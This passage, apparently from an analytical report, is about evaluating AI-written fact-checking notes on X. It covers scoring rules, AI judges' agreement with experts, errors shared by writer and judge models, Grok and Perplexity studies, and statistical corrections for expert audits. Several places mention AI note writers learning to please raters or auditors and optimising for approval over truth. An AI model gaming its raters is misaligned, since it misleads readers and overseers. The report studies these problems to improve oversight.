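| Alder County closed three of its 20 public libraries in 2025. | The annual report lists two closures; a newspaper says three | Contradicted |
| The public libraries that Alder County closed in 2025 were all in towns with another branch. | The annual report gives the addresses, and a map shows another branch in each town | Supported |
| Alder County raised its library budget by 4% in 2025. | The annual report gives this figure | Supported |

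The number of closures is the hardest claim to label because the library service's own report conflicts with a newspaper's account of it, and the checker has to trust the report. A checker that only counted the pages supporting each figure could get this wrong if other sites had copied the newspaper.

### How to combine the labels

The simplest score is the share of statements that are supported. Two of the three are supported here, so the note gets 67%. The main alternative is to fail a note if its central statement is wrong, which gives this note zero. A stricter rule is to fail a note for any error.

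| Note | Average | Any error fails the note | Any central error fails the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of closures, nothing else | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong number of closures, two correct details | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Right number of closures, one correct detail, wrong budget figure | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Right number of closures, two correct details | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average works reasonably well for a biography with 40 facts, where a reader mainly wants to know how reliable the text is overall, but it works badly for a note. The note with the wrong number scores 0% on its own, but adding two true sentences that don't answer the post raises its score to 67%. The average also depends on how the software splits the text. If it treats "Alder County did not close 12 libraries" as a separate statement, the expanded note scores 75%.

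The choice of rule can change the impression a study gives. When Wilde and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, its answers contained about 17 checkable claims each. The AI judge marked 4.3% of those claims false, but 41.1% of the answers contained at least one claim marked false. At the same error rate, about 12% of notes with three claims would contain an error, assuming the errors are independent.

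For a 280-character correction, the best main rule is to fail the note if it makes a central error. The note is meant to replace a false belief with a true one, and a reader of this note would wrongly believe that three libraries had closed. Three is much closer to the truth than 12, so the reader is better off than before, but an evaluation of accuracy shouldn't pass a correction whose own figure is wrong.

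The wrong budget figure matters too, because X would be showing a false statement to everyone who saw the post. It makes sense to report both the share of notes with a central error and the share with any error.

Evaluators should decide which statement is central before they see the labels, or they may be tempted to excuse an error by calling it minor. One workable test is whether the note still answers the post without that statement. If the central statement is unresolved, the whole note should count as unresolved. An average requires an arbitrary choice about how to count unresolved statements. If the detail about towns were unresolved, the note with the wrong number would score 33% if that detail counted as a failure and 50% if it were left out.

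CrowdNotes+, the system for health notes in *Beyond the Crowd*, also doesn't average the results of its checks, so doing well on a later check can't offset failing an earlier one.

### When every statement is true

A note can pass all of these rules and still mislead people. Suppose Alder County closed two libraries and cut ten others to one day a week. The note "Alder County closed two of its 20 libraries last year, not 12" is still true. But the post's author may have been counting those ten, and readers of the note would wrongly assume that the rest of the service was unaffected.

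True statements can also mislead when combined. A note might read, "Alder County hired a new library director in January. Two libraries closed in March." This suggests that the director closed them. If a flood closed them, both sentences are true but the implied connection is false. Splitting the note into separate claims removes that connection before anyone can check it.

Other notes answer a claim that the post didn't make. The note about the library budget is accurate, but the post was about closures. Mahadevan's AI writer tries to avoid this by declining to write when the fact-check it finds covers a related topic but doesn't directly address the post's claim. This is one of its two most common reasons for declining. Satire causes a similar problem, because a checker that sees only the note's statements will approve a factual correction of a joke.

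Evaluators therefore also need to judge the whole note against the post. *GitSearch* has an AI judge score from 1 to 5 whether a note addresses the post's main claim and whether it includes the essential context. The facts have to help resolve the claim, not just relate to the same topic.

To assess completeness, the judge compares the AI note with a human-written note on the same post that raters found helpful. This can reveal missing context, but it makes the assessment depend on the raters' preferences again. If raters approved a human note that left out the ten libraries with reduced hours, an AI note could also leave them out and still get full marks. A reference written by a specialist would be a better standard.

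### How AVeriTeC scores evidence

A checker can reach the right verdict by luck or from memory, so a good test has to grade its evidence as well as its verdict. AVeriTeC grades both, using real claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated. A system searches for evidence and then chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

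Since 2025, the AVeriTeC competition has used a method called Ev²R to grade the evidence. A language model breaks the human fact-checkers' evidence into single facts and measures how many of them the system found:

evidence recall = reference facts covered by the system's evidence ÷ all reference facts

Suppose the reference evidence on Alder County contains four facts: the county had 20 libraries, it closed two, and the name of each closed library. A system that finds only the first two facts has a recall of 0.5. The system's verdict counts as correct only if it matches the fact-checkers' verdict and the evidence score is above a set threshold. The threshold was 0.3 in a related competition on claims with images, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026).

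The scoring method can affect which system wins. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes a system that rose from third place to first without any major change, and attributes the rise partly to the new scoring. The old method compared the wording of the evidence, and a system could raise its score by submitting the same evidence more than once.

The new method still depends on how complete the reference evidence is. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a competition on climate claims, notes that systems may find relevant studies that the human annotators hadn't listed. In the library example, a checker that found the annual report could lose points if the reference evidence came only from the newspaper. A person should read unexpected evidence before it is counted as a failure.

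Finding evidence is often harder than interpreting it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on four sets of claims. Replacing the evidence the systems had found with evidence chosen by people raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On social media posts about climate, language models did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone, because much of that evidence was poor.

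The system that scored highest on biomedical claims, with 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, scored only 0.31 on the climate posts. So an AI judge that works well on vaccine notes needs to be tested on election notes before anyone uses it for them.

Newer language models have the same difficulty as the fairly old ones in that study. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2026). The models needed curated evidence to be reliable, even when they could reason at length and search the web.

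### How well AI judges match experts

Experts often disagree about whether a claim is supported. In Wilde and colleagues' test, the experts' agreement on this had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on what type of source an answer cited was higher, at 0.83.

Most of the disagreements over claims were about how strictly to read the wording. For example, experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence justified saying that "most states" held a certain view of the UN Security Council.

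A senior expert settled the disagreements, and the researchers compared an AI judge's labels with the final labels on about 300 claims. The AI judge was right about 74% of the time. Because the researchers had designed the test so that 20% of the claims were unsupported, a judge that called every claim supported would have been right about 80% of the time while catching no errors. The AI judge caught roughly three quarters of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the supported ones.

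The rule for combining labels matters even more with a judge like this. If the judge wrongly rejects each supported statement 25% of the time, independently, then a rule that fails notes for any rejected statement would fail 58% of perfectly accurate notes with three statements. A rule that fails notes only for a rejected central statement would fail 25% of them, which is still too many to use the results without human review.

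The judge may be better than these figures suggest. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of the cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One answer, for instance, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. The experts' instructions were to label ambiguous claims as true, so the judge was partly just being stricter than they were. (Reviewers who know that a judge has flagged a claim may also look harder for something wrong with it.)

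A bigger model doesn't necessarily help. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several small open models the same evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims.

| Judge | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Model with 9 billion parameters | 186 (62%) |
| Larger model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters | 156 (52%) |
| Majority of five answers from the 9-billion model | 196 (65%) |

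The bigger judges abstained much more often, and the verdicts they did reach were no more reliable. These percentages are lower than they would be on ordinary claims because the researchers included extra claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Those two verdicts are the hardest for AI to get right, and no system in AVeriTeC's second competition scored above 0.1 on either.

This is a serious weakness for checking notes, because evidence about new rumors is often insufficient and misleading posts often rely on cherry-picked facts. A judge that is rarely right in these cases will miss the notes that most need a person's attention.

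AI models make errors even when summarizing a document. *GauntletScore* (2026), which introduces a tool for checking claims against a supplied document, cites an October 2026 leaderboard for document summarization. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. A judge that summarizes its evidence before labeling a statement could therefore introduce an error.

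### Errors that the writer and the judge share

If the AI judge resembles the AI writer, it may make the same factual errors. Suppose the writer makes 40 false statements and the judge would normally miss a quarter of them, or 10. If 20 of the statements come from an error the judge shares, it misses all 20 and a quarter of the rest, or 25 in total.

Models share many errors. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. In other research they cite, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

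Using a judge from another company may not be enough to solve this problem. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which some models proposed evidence for a verdict and another model audited it. The verdicts that passed the audit were correct 77% to 81% of the time. Choosing an auditor from another model family did not make these verdicts more reliable or reduce the overlap between their errors and those of a single judge. A different model is still a sensible choice for grading AI notes, but evaluators need some human labels to check whether it catches different errors.

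AI judges can also favor their own writing, as researchers have shown with summaries. Claim-level evaluation may reduce this problem, because rewriting a note as plain statements removes much of its style. Evaluators can also hide which model wrote the note. They should hide any earlier verdict too, since a score in the instructions can sway the judge even if it is told to ignore it.

These problems make some results hard to interpret. Wilde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 to judge factual claims. GPT-5.5 was also the best of the four models graded, with no false claims in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 75.4% for the next best. It may have been the most accurate, and the judge could look things up online, but the size of its lead would be more convincing if a model from another company had judged the answers.

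### Old knowledge and new images

A model's information can be out of date, as it evidently was when AI writers called the sitting US president a private citizen. A judge relying on the same outdated information would approve those notes. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) quotes misinformation researcher Cameron Martel as saying that language models "don't have any existing corpus of information about what's happening currently". Web search helps, but an hour after an event there may be little to find.

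Judges can also give a verdict without evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only those about other claims, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can learn facts in training, but nobody could check them against the evidence supplied. A judge should therefore be required to quote the passage that supports each label. It should also be given the note's date so that it doesn't apply later information to the note.

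Tests of chatbots on false claims in the news give mixed results. In January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), though the test used only ten claims. Seven months later, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Stories that journalists have already investigated are probably easier for a chatbot to check than new rumors.

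Images and video need different evidence. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports that, in a set of claims combining text and images, 53.9% of the evidence should come from reverse image searches, which find other copies of a picture. A judge that reads only text can't do these searches. To check the note that misdated the Boston protest video, for example, a judge would have to find other footage of the same protest.

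This weakness matters most in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a large volume of AI-generated footage and recycled images in June 2025. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was more common in the 2026 war than in earlier conflicts and reached far more people.

In Wack and Warren's data, 89.8% of the fact-check requests that Grok answered were about a stated fact, and only about 5% questioned whether an image or video was authentic.

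### Grok and Perplexity against professional fact-checkers

The largest study of AI fact-checking on X covers the public replies that Grok and Perplexity post when users ask them about a post. These replies appear without approval from raters. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests from February to September 2025 and compared the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. A later version, which Wack and Warren describe, used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers.

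| Verdicts compared | Posts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok bot and fact-checkers | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity bot and fact-checkers | 100 | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with each other | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok-3 and fact-checkers, later version | 188 | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers with each other, later version | 188 | 59.3% |

It is fairer to compare Grok's 54.5% agreement with the professionals to their agreement with each other than to treat it as an accuracy rate. If one professional calls a post false and another calls it misleading, Grok can agree with only one of them. On the 100 posts, both bots fell significantly short of the professionals' agreement with each other. On the 188 posts, Grok-3 was only 1.4 points below it. This doesn't show that Grok improved, because the posts were different and the two figures may refer to different versions of it.

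On the same 100 posts, the versions of Grok that developers can use through its programming interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots through such interfaces, it couldn't tell which versions the public was using. The results of testing an AI judge therefore apply only to the exact model and setup tested.

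A model that matches one professional also can't necessarily replace a panel. Three people who make different mistakes can correct each other, but a model asked several times mostly repeats its mistakes. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, a vote of five answers from the same model got only ten more claims right out of 300 than a single answer did.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. The remaining 33.8% were milder disagreements, such as one bot choosing a middle rating.

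Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they had a Perplexity model review a sample of Grok's verdicts from early 2026. Among posts it could resolve, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures exclude Grok's mixed verdicts, which suggests the two systems differ mainly on claims that are partly true or hard to settle.

The bots' replies are also harder to check than notes. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data linked to a source or named one, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Still, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which didn't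 happen with Perplexity.

Glauser, who describes an earlier version of the study, reports that the bots also disagreed with Community Notes on 21% to 28% of the posts it had deemed misleading, calling them true. This range isn't an error rate for either system, because the bot may have been wrong, the note may have been wrong, or the note may have corrected a misleading detail in a post whose main claim was true. A professional fact-checker would have to read the post, the note and the evidence to find out which.

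## Combining ratings, expert samples and automated checks

Professional fact-checkers can't read every AI-written note. X's Community Writer alone submitted about 40,000 in four weeks of June 2026. But experts could read a sample of several hundred, an AI judge could grade every note, and X already has the helpfulness ratings. A sensible evaluation would use the experts' sample to estimate how many notes are wrong, the judge's grades to make that estimate more precise, and the ratings to measure how people receive the notes. Statistical methods for this exist, though nobody appears to have applied them to AI-written notes on X.

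### Which notes to read

The experts' sample needs to include notes with every outcome, even undecided and deleted ones. In an invented example, an AI writer proposes 10,000 notes in a month, and experts read 200 notes for each outcome.

| Outcome | Notes | Central errors in the sample | Estimated notes with a central error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1,400 | 4% | 56 |
| Not helpful | 400 | 40% | 160 |
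| Undecided | 6,200 | 10% | 620 |
| Deleted by the writer | 2,000 | 25% | 500 |
| All notes | 10,000 | 13.4% after weighting | 1,336 |

Readers of the notes that X shows need the 4% figure, and anyone judging the writer needs the 13.4% figure. Pooling the 800 notes without weighting would give 19.8%, which is wrong for both purposes because rejected notes make up a quarter of the sample but only 4% of the writer's output. A simple random sample of 800 notes would need no weighting, but only about 112 of them would have helpful status.

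Leaving out the deleted notes would lower the overall figure from 13.4% to about 10%. To include them, an auditor would need to get their text from X or save each note before its writer deletes it. Saving the cited pages at the same time also makes sense, because if the newspaper corrects its story about Alder County's libraries a week later, a reviewer who then opens the link will wrongly conclude that the note misquoted it.

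The sample should also include enough fact-checks on each major topic and by each major writer. Otherwise, a writer that avoids difficult subjects such as election rumors could look more accurate than one that covers them. Comparing the two on the same topics, or better, on the same posts, removes most of that advantage.

### How the reviewers should work

Reviewers should see the post, the note and the saved sources, but not who wrote the note, how people rated it or what status it got. A reviewer who knows that thousands of people found a note helpful may check it less carefully. Reviewers will sometimes recognize AI notes anyway, because these tend to be longer and cite more links. At the end, auditors can ask reviewers to guess which notes an AI wrote, then check whether the reviewers judged those notes more harshly.

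Two reviewers should independently grade each note for accuracy, grounding, relevance and need, with a third settling disagreements. In the earlier example with a true error rate of 3%, one reviewer would report about 7%, and counting only the errors that both reviewers flag would give about 2%. Adding the third reviewer gives 3.4%, and only about one note in ten needs that extra review. These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they all rely on the same bad source.

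For fast-moving stories, reviewers should also record what evidence was available when the writer submitted the note. Repeating an official figure may have been reasonable at the time, even if the figure was wrong. Readers got a false statement either way, but the error shows poor research only if the writer ignored available evidence.

### How many notes are enough

Finding no errors in 100 notes sounds like near-perfection. But if 3% of a writer's notes are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors about 5% of the time:

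0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. An error-free sample of 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

Comparing two writers takes more notes, because chance affects both samples. For error rates *a* and *b*, the number of notes needed from each writer is roughly:

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

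The 7.84 comes from the common choices of 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) and 5% significance (a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none). Telling a 3% error rate from a 6% one takes about 750 notes from each writer. With 205 notes from each, the size of the 2024 vaccine audit, a study would miss that difference about 70% of the time. Telling 3% from 4% would take about 5,300 notes from each.

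Bad sourcing may be much easier to study because it seems to be more common. In the test of CrowdNotes+, the AI judge failed about 25% of human-written health notes and 12% of AI-written ones on sourcing. If those were the true rates, about 140 notes of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

### Correcting the judge's count

An AI judge can grade every note, but it will miss some faulty notes and flag some sound ones. Experts can measure both kinds of mistake by grading a sample of the same notes. Suppose they find that the judge catches 80% of faulty notes and clears 92% of sound ones. If the judge flags 14% of a writer's notes, the estimated share of faulty notes is:

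(0.14 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) ≈ 8%

For example, if 83 of 1,000 notes are faulty, the judge correctly flags 67 of them and wrongly flags 73 of the other 917, for a total of 140. More than half of its flags are false alarms, so the uncorrected estimate of 14% faulty is much too high.

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for disease testing, where an imperfect test makes an illness look more or less common than it is. The formula is undefined if the test flags sick and healthy people equally often, because its denominator is then zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for AI judges.

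When faults are rare, the estimated fault rate depends heavily on how often the judge clears sound notes. If the judge's 92% clearance rate was measured on only 100 sound notes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 87% to 97%. That range alone moves the estimated fault rate from about 1% to about 15%, so readers can learn very little from a reported 8% without a margin of error.

It is also risky to measure the judge's mistakes on one writer's notes and apply the correction to another's. This example shows what could happen if the judge makes some of the same factual mistakes as the AI writer and so misses more of its errors.

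| | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faulty notes | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Faulty notes the judge catches | 80% | 50% |
| Sound notes the judge clears | 92% | 95% |
| Notes the judge flags | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Estimate, corrected with the judge's record on human notes | 8.3% | 2.1% |

The AI notes are worse, but the correction makes them look four times better. Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two AI judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, both judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. One judge came from the same family as the model whose answers it graded less accurately, but the other judge had the same trouble, so a shared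 family can't be the whole explanation. AI notes and human notes therefore each need their own expert sample until someone shows that the judge grades both equally well.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method starts from the experts' sample and uses the judge only to sharpen it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, drawing on a technique that survey statisticians had long used. For notes, the basic version is:

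estimated fault rate = judge's rate on all notes − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 14% of 20,000 notes by one writer. Experts grade a random 600 of the 20,000 and find 54 faulty, or 9%. The judge flags 90 of the same 600, or 15%, so it overstates the rate by six points. Subtracting six points from 14% gives an estimate of 8% for the full set. This is slightly lower than the experts' 9% because, by chance, the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

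The estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased, because the experts' sample is used to measure and remove the bias. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise, and the basic version can be less precise than using the experts' sample alone.

Later versions fix this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that a suitable weight can guarantee an estimate at least as precise as one from the expert sample alone. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies these formulas to a case where experts grade 600 of about 20,000 notes, the true fault rate is 8.3%, and the judge catches 80% of faulty notes and clears 92% of sound ones.

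| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | ±2.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, with the best weight | ±1.8 points |

When the judge makes this many errors and faults are this rare, two of the three ways of using it are worse than not using it. The third helps, making 600 expert-graded notes as informative as about 880 would be without the judge. It still requires expert grading, though, and a judge with fewer false alarms would help much more.

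An auditor could base the prediction on both the language model judge's verdict and the ratings, for example by giving extra weight to notes that raters on both sides tagged as incorrect. The margin of error will shrink further if raters notice errors that the judge misses, and the right weighting will keep the ratings from widening it if they don't. The auditor has to settle the formula before seeing the experts' verdicts. The experts have to grade a random sample, because if they read only the notes that the judge flagged, nobody can tell how many errors it missed.

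Auditors can use existing tools. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning sample sizes, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a version for samples that treat different groups of items separately, as the one above does.

All these methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. If the experts share a mistake, a larger sample and a better judge will measure their opinion more precisely but won't correct the mistake.

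### What fact-checkers have proposed

Fact-checkers have mostly asked for a role in producing and approving notes, rather than for audits. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts draw on their interviews with 29 fact-checkers to propose a tiered design. AI would sort incoming posts, volunteers would write quick notes on simple claims such as old photos presented as new, and professionals would investigate claims that are complicated, contested or potentially harmful. Volunteers could pass a claim up to the professionals.

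The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so most or all participants were predicting what AI writers would do rather than reacting to AI-written notes. All of them worked for fact-checking organizations, which would gain work from such a design. Sending scarce experts to the hardest claims is still a good use of their time, but it can't produce an error rate for notes in general, because the experts would see an unrepresentative set of them.

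The same is true of the closest precedent. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the news agency AFP reviewed notes for Birdwatch in the United States and Latin America. According to AFP (2025), its fact-checkers checked notes that Twitter's moderators thought needed further verification. AFP wants a similar arrangement on Meta's platforms. It described its Birdwatch work in a submission to Meta's Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its content decisions. The Board had asked for comments on Meta's plan to expand its own notes system beyond the United States.

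In another submission, *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on community notes* (2025), the network asks for a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers. Meta could approve their notes automatically, give their votes more weight or have them check each other's notes. In Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, the network also suggests that fact-checkers verify the crowd's notes so that urgent ones could skip the vote.

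Full Fact asked for pilots with enough data for independent evaluation, which is closer to an audit. Its own software narrows more than 200,000 possible claims a day to about 30, and a model then estimates which could do the most harm. An audit could use a similar model to choose extra notes to review on subjects where an error would be dangerous. Full Fact's proposal to have AI merge unpublished notes into "Super Notes" is less promising for accuracy. It wants that AI trained to win enough votes through clarity, sourcing and balance, which would bring back the problem of training on approval unless someone also checks the merged notes for truth.

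All of this requires data, and outsiders can't draw a sample without access to the notes. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) urged the Board to give no advice until Meta had released much more information, and said Meta should publish its notes and ratings before entering more countries.

The Oversight Board published its opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, on March 26, 2026. It doubted that agreement among raters reliably indicates accuracy in countries where organized networks spread disinformation. It called for researchers to have access to data like X's, and repeated earlier advice that Meta compare notes with professional fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume in dangerous situations. But its one formal recommendation was about choosing countries, with a report on the criteria every six months. It didn't adopt the fast lane or recommend an expert audit. The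 EFCSN (2026) welcomed the opinion as a call for a hybrid model, although the Board had said it made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep professional fact-checking.

In June, Meta answered in its *Community Notes PAO* that it was "implementing in part". Meta promised to update the Board on the program and on any criteria it considers for expansion, but it did not commit to measuring whether its notes are accurate. Meta had also told the Board that it doesn't plan to let AI accounts submit notes, though people may use AI to help write their own. So the process led to no audit on Meta's platforms, and it had no authority over X, where the AI writers are.

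### Who would choose the experts?

The most serious objection to expert review is that Community Notes exists partly to avoid it. De la Fuente and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the notes because they come from other users, and that many find them more persuasive than labels from fact-checking organizations. If a panel of professionals could overrule the crowd, people who distrust professionals might start to distrust the notes too. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument when Meta ended its US fact-checking program in January 2025, saying that experts have their own biases.

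DiResta and Mantzarlis reply that Zuckerberg offered no evidence of bias from eight years of fact-checking. They add that fact-checks can fall more heavily on one party simply because its supporters share more false claims, and that Community Notes has a political skew too. The EFCSN points out that politically balanced groups of ordinary people tend to reach the same verdicts as fact-checkers, and AFP notes that outside assessors check its compliance with nonpartisanship rules.

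These are reasonable answers to the charge of bias, but they won't necessarily win trust, because someone who thinks the whole profession leans left will not be reassured by its own certification. The Oversight Board also noted that expert-led systems, like crowds, can be captured or inconsistent.

A mixed panel is a better response. Contributors at opposite ends of X's main axis of disagreement could each choose half of the reviewers, and the audit could report each half's results separately. If both halves found errors in 4% of the notes that X shows, a partisan would have trouble dismissing the figure. If one half found 2% and the other 12%, the audit should report both numbers and list the disputed notes, because using a third reviewer to settle them would let whoever picked that reviewer determine the result. A mixed panel might split on a rumor like the one about Spencer Pratt's votes,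 as X's raters did. But most notes are about less divisive subjects, and the audit would show how much of the disagreement came from a few topics.

Reviewers should publish their verdicts with the evidence for each one. Readers could then check in the annual report whether Alder County closed two libraries. Published verdicts would also let other people find the panel's mistakes. Reviewers who might face harassment could remain anonymous.

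An audit could leave raters to decide which notes X shows and affect only how many notes an AI writer may submit. X already bases that quota on raters' approval. It could also halve the quota for any writer whose audited error rate was clearly above, say, 5%, so that writers could no longer earn a larger quota with notes that are popular but wrong. X should compare each writer with others on the same topics, because otherwise the penalty would give writers another reason to avoid difficult subjects.

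Such a rule would work only for AI writers that submit many notes. If reviewers find four errors in 50 notes, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 19%, too uncertain to justify a penalty. But X's own accounts produced more than 90% of AI writers' submissions in September 2026, so auditing those accounts alone would cover most of the AI notes that people see. X shouldn't choose the reviewers for those audits, because it runs the accounts.

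Writers might learn to please the auditors, as they now learn to please raters. This is a smaller worry because the auditors would open the sources and look for other evidence, so the easiest way to please them would usually be to get the facts right. Drawing the sample at random after notes are submitted would also keep writers from taking extra care only with the audited notes.

### Cost and speed

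Comparing 750 AI notes with 750 human notes means reviewing 1,500 notes. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every note, and a third does the same for one note in ten, the work takes 1,575 hours. At a hypothetical $60 an hour, it would cost about $95,000. DiResta and Mantzarlis report that Meta has spent over $100 million on professional fact-checking since 2016, so a large platform could afford this several times a year. A university or charity would find it harder, especially if it wanted separate results for elections, health and war.

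An audit might take weeks, so it would do nothing about a false note that millions of people are reading today. The fast lane would help with urgent claims, but it would also let professionals decide what appears under a post, which many users of Community Notes don't want. An audit avoids that conflict because it reviews notes after they appear. Between audits, the AI judge could grade new notes every day, with its grades corrected using the latest expert sample. Whenever X changes the model that writes its notes, experts would need to grade a new sample, since the judge may be better or worse at catching the new model's mistakes.
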